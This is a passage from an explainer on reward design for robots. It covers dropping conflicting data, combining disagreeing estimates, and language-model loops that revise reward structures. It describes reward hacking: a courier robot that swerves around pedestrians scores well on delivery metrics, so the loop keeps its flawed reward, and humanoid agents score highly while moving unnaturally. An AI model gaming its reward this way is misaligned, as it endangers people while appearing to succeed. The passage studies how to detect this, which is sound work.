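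Counting conflicts also favours whatever is most common in the data. If the 10 answers came from a different person instead of different weather, the rule would remove that person's preferences because they were outnumbered. Comparisons about rare dangers could disappear from a chatbot's training data in the same way. Yang and colleagues let users of their software choose which targets to drop, and they write that such trade-offs depend on scientific aims and can't be resolved by an algorithm alone.

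For rewards, it is sensible to exclude the comparisons from the fit but keep a list of them. Yang and colleagues' software records which targets it excluded and which constants they affected. A garden designer with such a record would see that all ten excluded answers came from wet days. They could then add a moisture sensor or, if that is too expensive, keep the robot indoors when it rains.

The method also works only when there is a conflict. At the courier's first site, a penalty of 2 fits every trip, so there is nothing to drop.

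### When two sources disagree

A designer with two sources of evidence may not want to drop either. Suppose the courier company's two estimates of the penalty, 2 from one site and 6 from the other, each have a standard error of 0.5. The textbook way to combine independent evidence is to multiply the probabilities the two sources assign to each possible value. This gives a penalty of 4 with a 95% range of 3.3 to 4.7, which excludes both original estimates. The standard error also falls to 0.35, which implies more certainty than either source gave alone, even though the two contradict each other.

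The multiplication is correct if both sources measure the same constant and differ only by chance. A gap of 4 points makes that very unlikely, so at least one of the assumptions behind the fits is wrong. A more accurate summary would treat every value from about 1 to 7 as plausible, a range that covers both estimates.

That wider range doesn't by itself change what the robot does. The courier's reward is a weighted sum, so its average over the possible penalties equals the reward with the average penalty. If the range is centred on 4, a robot that maximises expected reward will act as if the penalty were certain to be 4. The uncertainty matters only if the robot is cautious or can ask someone. Suppose it can brake hard once or take a five-minute detour, which loses 5 points. With a penalty of 4, braking is better by one point. A robot that compares worst cases, as the one in the garden did,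 takes the detour because braking could lose 6 points. If the true penalty at that site is 2, the robot loses 3 more points each time than it would by braking.

Widening the range for every constant would waste more information. Yang and colleagues' looser version applied the higher tolerance to all targets, and many observations no longer helped to determine the constants. Van Beek and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which the version of their method with the least accurate estimates often gave the most realistic uncertainty. So a designer should widen the range only for the constants on which the sources disagree. In the courier's reward, both sites could agree on the value of a minute, and its range could then stay as it is.

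However, being cautious about a constant's value can't make up for a missing feature. Changing the braking penalty can't lower the reward for the optimised trip. A robot that prepares for the worst penalty will avoid braking even more, and so may swerve around pedestrians more often. The disagreement between the sites is useful mainly as a reason to find out what differs between them.

### Letting software revise the structure

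That search for a missing feature used to need an engineer. Language models can now propose new components as well as new weights, which makes it easy to try many structures. Methods such as GRACE and *Beyond Pixels* do this in a loop, using each reward's score to guide the next revision.

The score determines which structural errors the loop can correct. Suppose a language model proposes three structures for the courier's reward. For each structure after fitting, the table gives the size of its errors on ten-minute trips with four hard brakings and the reward it would assign to the optimised trip, whose true reward is −11.

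| Structure | Error, first site only | Error, both sites | Reward for the optimised trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty for braking | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| A separate penalty for braking at each site | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A penalty for near-misses | 0 | 0 | −11 |

With data from the first site, all three structures get the same score, so the scores give no grounds for replacing the one the loop started with. Data from both sites rule out the single penalty but not the separate penalties. If the software breaks ties in favour of structures that use only the robot's existing sensors, it will choose separate penalties, which hide the omission. A third site with a different ratio of near-misses to braking would count against that choice, unless the language model adds a third penalty.

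Many systems instead score the agent after training, which exposes the reward to behaviour outside the recordings. But if the company scores its trained robots by delivery time and damaged parcels, a robot that swerves around pedestrians will score very well, and the loop will keep the reward that produced it. If a language model proposed a penalty for near-misses, the loop would reject it, because robots trained on it are slower. Trying more structures makes this worse, since a larger pool is more likely to contain one that scores well for the wrong reason. The humanoid agents in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which scored well but moved unnaturally, fit this description.

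Later rounds in that comparison mainly changed coefficients, so a system that can rewrite its components may in practice mostly adjust the constants, which were already easy to learn.

So misspecification can move into the score, but a score is easier to get right than a reward, for two reasons. It doesn't have to guide an agent through every step of learning, so it can be as simple as whether a peg is in its hole. The designer also needs it far less often. Training uses the reward at every step, perhaps millions of times, which is too often to ask a person. But in Gran Turismo, each run of Ma and colleagues' search produced only 20 trained agents to judge. At that rate, a courier company could have someone watch each robot for an hour in a simulated street and write down anything a pedestrian would object to.
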